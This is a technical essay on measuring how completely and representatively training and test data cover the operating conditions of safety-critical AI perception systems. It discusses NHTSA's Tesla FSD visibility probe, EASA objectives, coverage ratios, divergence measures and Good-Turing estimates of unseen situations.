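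In that case, the detector missed the vehicle, and the monitor failed to warn the driver in time that the detector was unreliable. In strong glare, a clear road and a road with a stopped car can produce almost the same image, so no amount of training would let a detector reliably determine from that image alone whether a car is there. The monitor's task is easier because it only needs to recognise that the image contains too little information. An algorithm that compares successive images might detect this even if it had never encountered that kind of glare.

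The warning must also come early enough for the driver to stop. At 60 mph a car travels about 27 metres per second. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard, at 7 m/s², needs about 91 metres to stop. The warning must therefore come at least about 3.4 seconds before the car would reach a stationary obstacle, and earlier if the driver is looking elsewhere. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asked Tesla how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility after it first comes into view, and how long it then takes to alert the driver. NHTSA also asked why Tesla had changed one alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime.

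Tesla began developing an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected, though not necessarily prevented, three of the nine crashes. The other six would apparently have happened anyway. Three in nine may be an optimistic forecast of the update's effect on future crashes, because Tesla already knew about at least one of the nine when it designed the update. In March NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

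It is unclear whether fog and glare were inside FSD's ODD. NHTSA collected public statements in which Tesla described the system as working wherever it is available and Elon Musk wrote that it "can operate in all conditions". These are marketing claims rather than an engineering specification, but a driver who had read them would have had little reason to switch FSD off in fog. NHTSA asked Tesla which conditions the system recognises and continues to drive in, which make it hand over control, and which it cannot recognise.

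Tesla's customers had driven 10 billion miles with the system by May 2026, but the nine crashes should be compared with the number of miles driven in glare, fog or dust, which Tesla has not published. NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led the company to report too few crashes, and it is examining six more incidents that may be related. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports further deaths with one of Tesla's assistance systems switched on, but nothing published so far connects those crashes to poor visibility.

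The latest official step appears to be NHTSA's letter of 2 July, which gave Tesla until 12 August to reply. The agency asked for the size of the training, validation and test sets behind two versions of the visibility software, and for the number of examples of fog, glare or airborne dust in each. With those numbers, NHTSA could tell whether the conditions were missing from the data. It would still need to know how varied the examples were, since ten thousand images of fog from one stretch of coast may be less useful than a thousand from fifty different places.

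## Measuring how well a data set covers the domain

The simplest measure of coverage is a count of examples for each condition, which is what NHTSA requested from Tesla for fog, glare and dust. Such counts don't show which combinations are missing. A data set can contain thousands of foggy images and thousands of night images without a single image of a foggy night. It can also contain every combination, but in proportions unlike those on the road. Engineers therefore check whether a data set is complete, meaning that every relevant combination of ODD conditions appears in it, and representative, meaning that conditions appear in the proportions expected in operation.

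### Why the two properties conflict

Suppose a team can afford to label 10,000 images, and one image in 100,000 in operation shows a cyclist on a snowy road at night. A representative set of 10,000 would probably contain no such image, and the team would need about 300,000 representative images for a 95% chance of including at least one. The team could instead replace 20 ordinary images with 20 of these, but this combination of conditions would then be 200 times as common in the data set as in operation. If the team did this for 200 equally rare combinations, 40% of the data set would show situations that make up only 0.2% of the images in operation.

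A complete data set can still give a misleading average if its proportions differ from those in the domain, as in the day and night example. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, describes two people testing a network that tells cats from dogs. One uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and reports an accuracy of 94%, while the other uses the reverse mix and reports 86%. Reweighting the results to match the actual ratio of cats to dogs in Germany gives 90.7% for both.

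A representative data set can still hide poor performance on one group, such as the wheelchair users in the earlier example. In another of Wiesbrock's examples, a railway system is required to miss at most one person in 100 million. It misses one light-skinned person in 10 billion and one dark-skinned person in 50 million. If the two groups are equally common, the average is about one in 100 million, so the system roughly meets the requirement even though it misses dark-skinned people twice as often as the limit allows. Testers can detect this only by setting a separate limit for each group and testing enough examples of each.

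EASA asks for both properties. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) sets out the objectives in EASA's guidance. Under DA-04, developers specify how complete and representative their training, validation and test data must be. Under DM-07, they show that the data follow the distribution prescribed for the inputs. DM-08 adds a final check that the test set covers the whole operational design domain (ODD), and under LM-16 developers are also expected to cover pairs of ODD parameters. EASA calls DM-08 and LM-16 "verification of verification" objectives. Both apply again whenever a developer reuses an approved model, even if only the hardware changes and no new data are needed.

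The guidance gives no formula or threshold for either property. EASA has since proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, published for comment on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's notice *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). Meanwhile, researchers have suggested their own measures.

### Counting covered combinations

A team at the German Aerospace Center has turned completeness into a calculation. The procedure, which Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, describe, starts from the list of ODD parameters and has five steps:

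1. Engineers group parameters that describe similar conditions, such as the type and the intensity of precipitation. They check that the grouping does not hide a difference that matters for safety.
2. They look for dependencies between the remaining parameters. Some follow from physics and have an exact equation, while others are statistical and need an estimate from data.
3. They remove combinations that are impossible or harmless. They may remove combinations that are merely improbable only if the certification authority agrees.
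4. They divide the range of each parameter into bins, with narrower bins where small differences matter more for safety.
5. They count a combination of bins as covered if at least one recorded example falls into it.

The coverage ratio is

r = (covered combinations) / (all combinations left after step 3),

and the data are complete only if r = 1. Otherwise the program lists the empty combinations, and the engineers simulate them and count again.

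Stefani and colleagues tried the procedure on VerticalCAS, which advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Its inputs are the altitude difference between the two aircraft (100 bins), the vertical speed of each (32 bins per aircraft), the number of seconds until they are closest (60 bins), and the previous advice (9 bins). This gives 55,296,000 combinations.

The team first reduced the intruder's vertical speed and the previous advice to a single bin each, which left 100 × 32 × 60 = 192,000 combinations. It then removed combinations using two rules. The first comes from the aircraft's maximum vertical speed of 3,200 feet per minute, or 53.3 feet per second. The team counts a vertical gap of less than 100 feet as a conflict, so with τ seconds left, a conflict is possible only from an altitude difference of at most

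h_max(τ) = min(1500, 100 + 53.3 · τ) feet.

With 15 seconds left, for example, the limit is 900 feet, and the team removed every combination above it. The second rule removed encounters in which the aircraft are already moving apart vertically. Together the rules cut the number of combinations by 60.2%, to 76,416.

The recordings came from earlier simulations that the team had not designed for coverage. Their 1.97 million rows filled only 6,455 of the 192,000 combinations, or 3.36%. Of the 76,416 combinations left after applying the two rules, they filled 2,001, or 2.62%. The ratio fell because the rules removed more than two thirds of the filled combinations but about 60% of all combinations. The recordings probably filled so many of the removed combinations because the simulated aircraft spent much of their time moving apart after an avoidance manoeuvre.

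Stefani and colleagues state that the reduction discards no combination that matters for safety. This claim is convincing for the first rule but less so for the second. Suppose an aircraft is 50 feet below the intruder and descending at 100 feet per minute, with six seconds until they pass. The vertical gap is growing, but it will still be only 60 feet when they pass, which is a conflict by the team's definition. A wrong instruction to climb could also turn a safe encounter into a dangerous one, so testers would want to know what the system advises in these cases.

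The much larger cut, from 55 million to 192,000, came from fixing the intruder's vertical speed. The team did this because the intruder always flew level in its simulations, not because of any physical limit. Even a data set with a ratio of 1 would therefore not cover encounters with a climbing or descending intruder.

The target of r = 1 is also stricter than the pairwise coverage anticipated in LM-16. The 192,000 combinations contain only 11,120 different pairs of bins, and 6,000 well-chosen states could include every pair. That is fewer than the 6,455 combinations the recordings already filled. A data set of about this size could therefore cover 3% of the combinations and 100% of the pairs.

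The inputs of VerticalCAS are state variables, a few numbers that describe the encounter, rather than images. States in the same combination differ by at most 30 feet in altitude, 200 feet per minute in vertical speed and one second in time, so one example can reasonably represent the rest. One camera image can't represent a whole combination, because scenes that fit the same description can look very different, as with the shuttle's street lighting. The procedure also excludes purely categorical parameters, such as object type, unless engineers can put the categories in a meaningful order.

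### Comparing proportions

To measure representativeness, engineers need a target distribution to compare the data with. Stefani and colleagues take the target from operational recordings if there are any, and otherwise from simulations, a plausible statistical assumption or expert judgement, in that order of preference. They divide each parameter into bins and compare each bin's target share, pᵢ, with its share of the data, qᵢ.

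They use two measures. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is

D = Σ pᵢ · ln(pᵢ / qᵢ).

It is zero if all the shares match, and it reacts strongly to bins that are common in the target but rare in the data. Cramér's V, in the form used for this comparison, is

V = √( Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ)² / pᵢ ).

The following invented example compares two data sets with the weather expected on a shuttle's route:

| | Expected | Data set A | Data set B |
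|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 70% | 80% | 80% |
| Rain | 20% | 16% | 17% |
| Fog | 7% | 3% | 3% |
| Snow | 3% | 1% | 0% |
| D | | 0.043 | 0.31 |
| V | | 0.24 | 0.27 |

For data set A, the four terms of D are −0.0935, 0.0446, 0.0593 and 0.0330, which add up to 0.0434. Stefani and colleagues propose rating a D below 0.05 as "excellent" and a D of 0.5 or more as a "fail". Data set A is therefore rated excellent, although it has a third of the expected snow and less than half the expected fog. Its V of 0.24 is only "moderate".

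Data set B has no snow, so D would be infinite. Stefani and colleagues avoid this by giving each empty bin a share of one in a million, which makes D 0.31, or "poor". A share of one in a thousand would make D 0.10, or "good", and one in a billion would make it 0.51, or "fail". The rating of a data set without snow thus depends on an arbitrary small number, so it matters that their full criterion first requires at least one example in every bin. V hardly changes when snow is missing.

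EASA's guidance also mentions the chi-squared test, a standard way to check whether data could have come from a given distribution. The test computes

χ² = n · V²,

where n is the number of examples, and rejects the match if χ² exceeds a threshold. With four bins the threshold is about 7.8. Suppose a third data set matches the expected weather except that it has 70.2% dry images and 19.8% rain. With 10,000 images χ² is 0.26, and the data set passes easily. With 1.97 million it is 51, and the data set fails with the same negligible difference.

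Stefani and colleagues found this problem in their simulation data. The test rejected every parameter, including one that matched its target almost perfectly, so they dropped the test. The rejections may also be partly due to dependence in the data, since the test assumes independent examples and successive rows from one simulated flight are not independent.

These are the results for six inputs of the vertical system and its horizontal counterpart:

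| Input | Bins with data | D | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude difference (vertical) | 89.65% | 1.04 | 0.17 |
| Own vertical speed (vertical) | 64.35% | 1.55 | 0.24 |
| Time to closest point (vertical) | 100% | 0.0002 | 0.001 |
| Direction of intruder (horizontal) | 99.41% | 1.12 | 0.28 |
| Relative heading (horizontal) | 95.29% | 1.16 | 0.56 |
| Distance to intruder (horizontal) | 100% | 0.02 | 0.02 |

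The data for altitude difference had one property without the other. They filled nearly 90% of the bins but failed on D, because most recorded differences were under 500 feet while the target was a broad bell curve reaching to 2,800 feet. The failure may be due more to the target than to the data, since experts had assumed the bell curve, and Stefani and colleagues note that realistic encounters do cluster at small altitude differences.

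The published values of V seem too low for the published formula. For the time to the closest point, a V of 0.0013 and 1.97 million rows give a χ² of only about 3, low enough to pass the test, yet this input failed. The numbers would fit if the team had also divided χ² by the number of bins minus one, a step its discussion mentions. With the published formula, the altitude difference would have a V of about 1.7. All four inputs that fail on D would then also fail on V, and the apparent disagreement between the two measures would largely disappear.

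A more basic weakness is that the study checks one parameter at a time. Suppose 20% of driving is in rain, 30% is at night, and the two are independent, so 6% of driving is on rainy nights. A data set with rain only during the day can match the rain and night percentages exactly, with D = 0 for each, and still contain no rainy nights. The vertical system's data have gaps of this kind. For each of its three inputs, the data filled between 64% and 100% of the bins, but in the completeness study, which used slightly different ranges, only 3.36% of the combinations contained any data.

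### Sampling test cases for a train

To avoid such gaps, engineers need a target for the combinations as well. A table with the probability of every combination on a street or a railway line would be far too large to write by hand. Wiesbrock's solution is a "probabilistically extended ontology". An ontology is a structured list of the things that can occur in a domain, with their properties and relations, and the extension adds how often they occur.

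His main example is automatic train operation. The list includes weather, track, signals, roads that cross the line, stations, forests and vehicles. A stretch of track consists of three to seven parts, each with a length, a curvature and a direction. Engineers first write down how often each value occurs overall, regardless of the other attributes. These marginal frequencies are fairly easy to find. For instance, weather services publish how often it snows, and railway institutes could supply the mix of urban, regional, freight and high-speed lines.

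Engineers then add the dependencies. Some are strict rules, such as no snow in warm weather, and others are tendencies, such as high-speed lines having longer and straighter parts than urban lines. For a tendency, engineers choose a simple function and a noise level that sets how closely the values follow it. An algorithm then looks for joint probabilities that fit the dependencies as well as possible without changing the marginal frequencies.

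A small case shows the effect of a strict rule. Suppose it is warm 60% of the time and cold 40%, and it snows 10% of the time. If temperature and snow were independent, warm weather with snow would have a probability of 6%. The rule moves all the snow into the cold periods:

| | Snow | No snow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 0% | 60% | 60% |
| Cold | 10% | 30% | 40% |
| Total | 10% | 90% | 100% |

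The totals are unchanged, but the chance of snow in cold weather is now 25%.

A program then draws test cases at random from the finished model. It first draws an abstract case, such as five track parts, the first of which is short and curves left. It then picks exact values within each category, so a "fast" vehicle might travel at 87 km/h. A simulator turns the case into images for the detector. The German research project AI-LOK tried a rudimentary version of this process for obstacle detection on railways.

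Because the cases are a random sample, statistics can tell the testers when to stop. If p is the expected failure rate and d the acceptable error in measuring it, the number of cases they need for 95% confidence is about

n = (1.96 / d)² · p.

Measuring a failure rate of about 0.5% to within 0.1 percentage points takes about 19,000 cases. Wiesbrock mentions a requirement to detect 99.9999% of people on the track. If the true failure rate were half the permitted one in a million, showing that the system meets this requirement would take about 7.7 million cases. Testing that many may be feasible in a simulator, but hardly with labelled recordings.

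The result applies to the railway as modelled, and any error in the frequencies carries over to the estimated failure rate. In Wiesbrock's example, cars do not slow down as they approach a crossing, because the model leaves out dependencies between moving objects, and more samples would not correct that. He argues that a rough model is still better than none, and in his experiments even rough statistical models did better than selecting combinations without regard to frequency. Ideally, engineers would refine the categories until the detector is equally likely to fail on every case within a category, but he concedes that they can hardly do this systematically.

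### Looking for likely failures

A team that can inspect only a few hundred images may not want a representative sample, since most of its images would be easy. In *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC*, Hüger (2026) proposes choosing the images by risk instead. RISC stands for risk-informed slice coverage, and a slice is a group of images that share a risky condition.

Hüger asked a language model for conditions that could endanger pedestrians, and reduced its suggestions to six that a program could tag automatically. Each condition has a weight that reflects how severe, common and hard to detect the danger is, and how likely people are to rely too much on the system there. The weights are 0.23 for pedestrians close to vehicles (who may be partly hidden), 0.19 for night, 0.15 for small or distant pedestrians, 0.11 for glare, 0.08 for crowds and 0.05 for motion blur. An image's score is the sum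 of the weights of its tags.

In the experiment, the program, RISC, scored 1,000 images from a car's front camera and selected the 200 with the highest scores. Hüger used the small detector YOLOv8n to compare them with 200 random images and 200 chosen by simple rules. The "critical failure discovery rate" was 34.0% for the random images, 35.0% for those chosen by simple rules and 98.5% for those chosen by RISC.

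An image counts as a discovery only if the detector missed at least one pedestrian in it and it has at least one risk tag, so this rate is not the share of pedestrians the detector missed. Of the 1,000 images, 634 had no tag and could not count. A random sample would therefore be expected to reach at most about 37%, while all 200 RISC images had a tag by design.

That difference accounts for most of the increase. A random set of 200 would contain about 73 tagged images, and 68 in Hüger's random set counted as discoveries. So the detector missed someone in roughly 93% of the tagged random images, compared with 98.5% of the RISC images. It would be fairer to count every image with a missed pedestrian, tagged or not, or to have people who had not seen the tags judge which misses were dangerous.

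The tags also depend partly on a detector, because a program can tag a crowd or a distant pedestrian only if the detector finds at least some of the people in the image. If the detector misses everyone, which is the worst kind of failure, the image gets none of these tags and will probably not be selected. This may help explain why the detector missed 87.3% of all labelled pedestrians in the RISC images but 95.5% in the random ones. Hüger notes this dependence and warns against treating the rates as measures of robustness.

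Selection can't make up for missing data either. Only two of the 1,000 images were taken at night, and three had glare. RISC selected both night images but none with glare. Hüger advises reporting results together with the slices that have too few examples. Here, that would keep readers from taking these figures as evidence about night driving.

### Finding conditions that are not on the list

Hüger's program could tag only conditions that the language model had suggested and he had kept. Researchers at Bosch and the University of Kaiserslautern have tried to find triggering conditions that experts left off their list. Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2023), in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, studied why a lidar system overlooks vehicles and other objects.

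Two experts first drew a Bayesian network of likely causes, including weather, reflections and objects that hide one another. In such a network, arrows lead from causes to effects, and each effect has a table of probabilities. The team filled in the tables from 80% of the data and used the rest to look for surprising observations. An observation is surprising if its probability, given its known causes, is within the lowest 5% of those in the training data. The program flags a scene if more than 5% of its observations are surprising.

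Suppose that overlooking a fully visible car is among the least probable 5% of outcomes. If the system overlooks four of the 20 fully visible cars in one scene, 20% of the observations are surprising, and the program flags the scene. Experts then examine the scene for a cause missing from the diagram.

For overlooked objects, the experts examined 62 flagged scenes. They found a possible new cause in 33 and attributed the other 29 to chance. The possible causes included dense traffic, unusual vehicle sizes, cars loaded on a trailer and errors in the labels. The team then added some of these causes to the diagram, one at a time, and counted the flagged scenes again. Adding a real cause should reduce the count, because it makes some of the surprises predictable.

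Adding traffic density reduced the number of flagged scenes by 24.5%, and the experts accepted it. Adding whether a vehicle was parked, stopped or moving increased the number by 29.0%, and they rejected it. Adding the distinction between urban and highway driving reduced the number by only 4.2%, which the experts called inconclusive because the data contained 863 urban observations and 199,645 from highways. They could not test the cars on trailers because the data had no label for them.

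An accepted cause can become a new parameter in the ODD and in the coverage count. But the method finds a condition only if it occurs in the recordings, disturbs the system enough to stand out, and can be recognised by an expert. For example, a flood cannot produce a surprising scene if no car has recorded it. Adee and colleagues accept that the diagram may remain incomplete after many rounds. Even traffic density might be a proxy for an unidentified cause.

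### When a high coverage figure misleads

A combination counts as covered once the team has tested it, even if the system handles it incorrectly. If a detector fails on 20% of the images in a combination, testing one image has an 80% chance of missing the problem. Testers would need 14 independent images for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Stefani and colleagues call their ratio necessary but not sufficient for safety, and suggest adding tests with deliberate faults to get stronger evidence for each region.

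Like the missing mass, the ratio depends on how finely engineers divide the conditions. The shuttle's ODD, for example, allowed rain of up to 4 mm per hour. If every rainy recording has less than 1 mm per hour, a single bin for all permitted rain is covered, but if engineers split that range into four equal bins, only one is covered. A team could reach 100% by merging bins until none is empty. To prevent this, the team needs to fix the bins before it looks at the results, as Stefani and colleagues require for their measure of representativeness.

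Leaving out a factor inflates the ratio in the same way. If the intruder's 32 bins for vertical speed were restored to the VerticalCAS count, coverage before the two rules would fall from 3.36% to about 0.1%. The German team knew about that factor and could have included it, but no one can calculate the correction for a factor that nobody has listed.

*What Did I Learn?* (Braat, Buermann and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Dutch research organisation TNO, provides some evidence on whether coverage predicts mistakes. The researchers trained a trajectory planner, which predicts the path a car should take, on recordings from Singapore and tested it in Boston. They described each scene by nine patterns, such as driving on a straight road or entering a roundabout, and counted how often the same combination occurred in the training data. They then lowered the score of complex scenes, assuming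 that a planner needs more practice with them.

The planner made somewhat smaller errors in scenes with higher scores, but the correlation was only about −0.1, so the score explained roughly 1% of the variation in the errors. Because the score mixes coverage with complexity and the study tested a planner, the result doesn't show how well coverage alone would predict a detector's mistakes. Braat and colleagues suggest that their patterns leave out details that affect performance, and that a planner sometimes handles an unfamiliar scene well.

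None of the nine patterns matched 1,618 of the Boston scenes (2%) or 5,457 of the Singapore scenes (3%). In one of these scenes, the car seemed to be in a car park. From scenes like this, engineers can at least tell that their list of patterns is incomplete. But a scene with a deer on a straight road would match the straight-road pattern, so the program would count it as covered.

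## Estimating the probability of situations the data do not contain

Coverage counts depend on a list of conditions, and nobody can check that list against situations no one has thought of. A statistical method partly avoids this problem. It estimates the missing mass, the total probability of all the types of situation absent from a record, using the types that appear in the record exactly once.

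Alan Turing developed the Good-Turing estimator while breaking the German navy's Enigma code. McAllester and Schapire's *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators* recounts that operators picked three-letter sequences from a book, and Turing wanted to know how likely the next sequence was to repeat an earlier one. His colleague I. J. Good published the analysis in 1953.

### Types that occur once

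A team has recorded n independent encounters and sorted them into types. It removes one encounter and checks whether the other n − 1 include its type. If they don't, that encounter would have been new to the rest of the record. The team puts it back and does the same for every other encounter. The ones that turn out to be new are exactly those whose type occurred once, which statisticians call singletons. With N₁ for the number of singletons, their share is

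M̂ = N₁ / n.

This is the Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass. A type with probability pᵢ is a singleton with probability n · pᵢ · (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, so on average the estimate equals

E[N₁ / n] = Σ pᵢ · (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹,

which is the expected missing mass of a record with n − 1 encounters. The real record has one more, so the estimate is slightly too high on average, by at most 1/n. The team needs to know neither how many types exist nor how common they are.

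If 120 types of encounter appear exactly once among 10,000 independent encounters, the estimated probability that the next encounter will be of a type the team has never recorded is 120/10,000 = 1.2%, or about one in 83. The estimate does not identify those types.

### How much the record guarantees

A record can have few singletons by luck. McAllester and Schapire proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true missing mass M₀ satisfies

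M₀ ≤ N₁/n + (2√2 + √3) · √(ln(3/δ) / n).

The constant is the sum of three allowances for chance: √3 for missing types with a probability above 1/n, √2 for rarer missing types, and √2 for variation in the number of singletons. For 10,000 encounters and 95% confidence, the margin is 4.56 × 0.0202, or 9.2 percentage points. The upper limit is therefore 10.4%, almost nine times the estimate.

*Optimal Discovery with Probabilistic Expert Advice* (Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier, 2012) gives a tighter margin of (1 + √2) · √(ln(4/δ)/n), which puts the missing mass in the example between 0 and 6.3%. Even a record with no singletons would guarantee only that the missing mass is at most 5.1%. The margin is proportional to 1/√n, so reducing it to a tenth of a percentage point would take about 25 million encounters.

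The limits are this loose because they have to hold for every possible distribution of types. The typical error is much smaller. Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh (2017), in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*, show that the expected squared error is approximately

(1/n) · [2N₂/n + (N₁/n) · (1 − N₁/n)],

where N₂ is the number of types that occurred twice. If N₂ is 50, the typical error is about 0.15 percentage points, and even for the least favourable distribution it is only about 0.8. Lee and Böhme found estimators with roughly 80% of Good-Turing's squared error, which reduces the typical error by about a tenth.

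The team can get a better guarantee from the same data by splitting the record in half. Suppose 100 of the last 5,000 encounters belong to types absent from the first 5,000. Each later encounter is an independent trial with the same unknown chance of being new to the first half, so the ordinary statistics of proportions apply. That chance is the first half's missing mass, and with 95% confidence it is below 2.4%. The missing mass of the whole record cannot be larger.

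A large missing mass (the total probability of the types absent from the data) could consist of a few fairly common types or many rare ones. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (Painsky, 2022) gives an upper bound on the probability of the most common missing type. For 10,000 encounters and 95% confidence, the bound is about 0.1%, however many types exist.

*Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) addresses the same question by adding one imaginary category to the known ones and calculating how many scenarios a data set would need to contain them all. A single category with a probability of 0.1% has a 95% chance of appearing within about 3,000 independent scenarios. But if there were 100 such categories, the chance that 3,000 scenarios include all of them would be below 1%. Painsky's limit, by contrast, covers any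 number of missing types at once.

Relative error is harder to control. For a rare but deadly kind of situation, the difference between a probability of 0.01% and one of 0.1% matters a great deal, although both are close to zero. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) reports that no estimator of the missing mass has a relative error that shrinks to zero for every distribution as the record grows.

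### Types with too few examples

Types with too few examples matter as well as missing ones, and Pal and colleagues call the total probability of both the blind-spot mass. For a threshold τ,

B(τ) = Σ pᵢ, summed over the types with fewer than τ examples.

At τ = 1 this is the missing mass. Their split of a model's accuracy A, applied earlier to a miss rate, is

A = (1 − B) · A_supported + B · A_under-supported.

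The equation limits overall accuracy only if the model's performance on the under-supported types is known, although Pal and colleagues describe it as a ceiling. If B is 95% and accuracy on the supported types is 99%, overall accuracy could be anywhere from 5% to 99.95%.

Their evidence comes from wearable sensors and hospital records, not from driving. The activity recordings described earlier consist of 1,533 five-second windows from two people. Dividing the 14 activities by six ranges of sensor tilt gives 44 observed states, and dividing them further by three levels of intensity gives 78. The blind-spot mass rises at each step.

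Their headline figure of about 95%, for a threshold of five examples, comes from two other data sets. One has 1,674 windows of movement, with tilt and intensity divided more finely. The other has 275 hospital admissions, sorted by the first four characters of the main diagnosis code. Both gave 94.9%. In the hospital data, this means about 261 of the 275 admissions had a diagnosis that occurred fewer than five times, which is unsurprising with so few patients and so many possible diagnoses.

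Pal and colleagues treat the agreement as evidence that such gaps are a general property of machine learning in use. But each figure depends on the sample size and how detailed the description is, so other choices would have given different percentages, and neither figure can be applied to road scenes.

There is also a problem with the calculation. The paper presents blind-spot mass as a Good-Turing method, but its published results use observed frequencies as probabilities. A state that occurred k times gets k/n, and a state that never occurred gets zero. At τ = 1 the result is therefore always zero, whatever the data. Good-Turing assigns N₁/n to the unseen types and, in general, (k + 1) · Nₖ₊₁/n to all the types that occurred k times. Added up, the two methods give

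observed frequencies: (N₁ + 2N₂ + … + (τ − 1) · N_τ₋₁) / n,

Good-Turing: (N₁ + 2N₂ + … + τ · N_τ) / n.

The Good-Turing sum has one more term, so the published figure for a threshold of five equals the Good-Turing figure for a threshold of four. If the 10,000 encounters include 120 types seen once, 50 seen twice, 30 three times, 22 four times and 18 five times, observed frequencies give 4.0% for a threshold of five and Good-Turing gives 4.9%. The correction could raise the published 95% by at most five points, so the finding that most states had few examples still holds. The published calculation gives no estimate for situations that nobody has recorded.

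### Surprises per mile

Test teams can apply similar reasoning by counting only the encounters that surprise them, without sorting every one. Philip Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, describes this practice in *Surprise Metrics (Metrics Episode 12)* (2020). A surprise is a gap in the requirements or something in the environment that the team did not know about. Ordinary programming errors don't count, and not every takeover by a safety driver does. The team has to investigate each incident, including odd behaviour that did no harm, to decide whether it reveals a gap.

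If surprises occur every hour during testing, they will probably occur about as often after release. Koopman would therefore want a company to show, before it deploys its cars, that the rate is acceptably low and that the cars respond safely when a surprise occurs. A rising rate can mean that the software has become worse at handling new situations or that the world has changed.

The rate of surprises alone doesn't show whether fixing each one will help. In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, Koopman (2018) compares two cases that both begin with one surprise per million miles. In the first, there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles. A billion miles of testing reveals each kind about ten times, and with luck the team fixes them all. In the second, there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles. The same testing reveals only 1% of them, and after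 the team fixes those, a surprise still occurs every 1.01 million miles.

The number of singletons, meaning surprises that are the only one of their kind, distinguishes the two cases. If nothing were fixed, each test would produce about 1,000 surprises. Almost none would be singletons in the first case, while about 990 would be in the second. Dividing 990 by a billion miles gives a rate of one new kind per 1.01 million miles, which matches Koopman's figure. To use this check, a team has to keep logging each kind of surprise after fixing it, because otherwise every kind would appear only once in the log.

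A discovery curve plots the number of different kinds found against the miles driven. Software companies have fitted such curves to bug counts for more than 40 years to predict how many bugs remain, and Koopman warns that each of the many models has its own assumptions. Suppose a team has found 200 kinds of surprise after 100,000 miles and 800 after a million. A power law through these points, in which ten times the mileage gives four times the total, predicts 2,400 more kinds by 10 million miles. The curve

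K(m) = 861 · (1 − e^(−2.64m)),

with m in millions of miles, passes through the same two points but levels off, and it predicts only about 60 more.

More points along the way would separate these two curves, but they would not rule out another curve that fits all the miles driven so far and differs only later. The Good-Turing estimate does not require choosing a curve, because it estimates only the probability that the next encounter will be new, which is the slope of the curve where testing stopped. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) argues that if rare surprises are numerous enough, test driving and fixing each failure may never make a vehicle acceptably safe, so the vehicle must also detect when it is facing something new.

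### When the assumptions fail

Driving data easily violate the assumption of independence. An overturned caravan that is in view for three seconds at ten frames per second appears in 30 frames. A team that counts frames would not record it as a singleton, although the car met it only once. Counting frames can therefore give an estimated missing mass of zero even for a record full of unique events. The movement data from the two people have a milder form of this problem, because each five-second window overlaps the next by half.

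*Just Wing It* (2024) addresses sequences in which each observation depends on the previous one. Its method leaves out a window of neighbouring observations instead of a single observation. For driving, the window could be a complete drive. If another 300 of the 10,000 encounters are of types that occurred several times, but all within one drive, the estimate rises from 1.2% to 4.2%. For the 7,000 dark traffic signals in San Francisco, the window would have to cover the whole power cut and every car in the city.

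Good-Turing also assumes that the next encounter comes from the same distribution as the recorded ones. The shuttle team that recorded from February to July could have very few singletons and still meet many new types in October. The team can check for change within the recorded months by estimating the missing mass from the earlier months and comparing it with the share of later encounters that are of new types. If the estimate was 1.2% and 3% of July's encounters were of new types, the distribution has probably changed. This check can't detect changes that happen after July.

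Test drives can differ from deployment as well. Suppose 60 of the 120 singletons came from the 1,000 encounters at night and 60 from the 9,000 by day. The missing mass is then about 6% for night driving and 0.7% for day driving. In a city where 40% of encounters happen at night, the estimate is

0.6 × 0.7% + 0.4 × 6% = 2.8%.

If the team never drove at night, it has no night data to reweight. Collections of selected scenes, such as WOD-E2E, pose a similar problem because their singletons (situations that appear only once) partly reflect the criteria used by the filters and reviewers.

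Labelling errors affect the count of singletons more than the counts of common types. If labellers mistakenly assign 50 of the 10,000 encounters to odd combinations, they could create 50 of the 120 singletons. Automatic labelling can cause the opposite error, for example by labelling an unfamiliar animal "dog". A team that adds new types halfway through the count also has to relabel the earlier encounters, or it will mistake a change in definitions for the appearance of new situations.

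### Deciding what counts as a type

The estimate, like the missing mass itself, depends on how finely the team describes its 10,000 encounters. In this invented example, each of the first three descriptions adds detail to the one before:

| What defines a type | Types seen | Seen once | Estimated missing mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of road user | 9 | 0 | 0% |
| Also light and weather | 640 | 120 | 1.2% |
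| Also clothing and posture | 4,100 | 2,300 | 23% |
| The exact image | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100% |

Adding detail to the list of situation types never lowers the estimate, because an encounter that was the only one of its type remains the only one. However, a list with too little detail can group together situations that differ in ways that matter for safety.

Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* compares a pedestrian resting a hand on a fixed stop sign with a construction worker holding a stop sign on a pole. A list with the entries "person", "pole" and "stop sign" would treat the two scenes as the same type. The car should stop at the fixed sign and then proceed when the way is clear, but at the worker's sign it must wait until the worker turns the sign.

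One remedy is to merge or separate conditions according to their effect on the detector, as with asphalt and concrete earlier, but engineers can test this effect only for common conditions. They need about 2,300 pedestrians in each group for an 80% chance of distinguishing miss rates of 1% and 2%, and a singleton provides only one pedestrian.

Bubeck and colleagues suggest a way around this. They wanted to find the rare faults that could bring down a power grid, so they estimated the missing mass of "interesting" items alone. For a detector, the interesting types are those that make it fail. If it missed the pedestrian in nine of the 120 singletons, the estimated probability of meeting a new type that causes a miss is 9/10,000, or 0.09%. Dividing coats by colour would not change this figure if the detector recognises pedestrians in coats of every colour.

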